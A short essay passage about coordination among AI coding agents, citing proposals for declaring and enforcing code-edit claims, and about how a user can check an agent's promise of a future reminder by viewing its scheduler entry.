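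*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents working at the same time declare which parts of the code they will change and that software enforce those declarations, but its main test has not yet been done. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Khatua and colleagues also want to train agents to coordinate, since better instructions made little difference.

A programmer can test code as soon as an agent says the code is finished, but nobody can test in advance whether a promised reminder will arrive. The agent can still show the user the entry in its scheduler. Like Ben turning down an invitation to the coast, this doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its promise, but it lets the user see that the agent has prepared to keep it.
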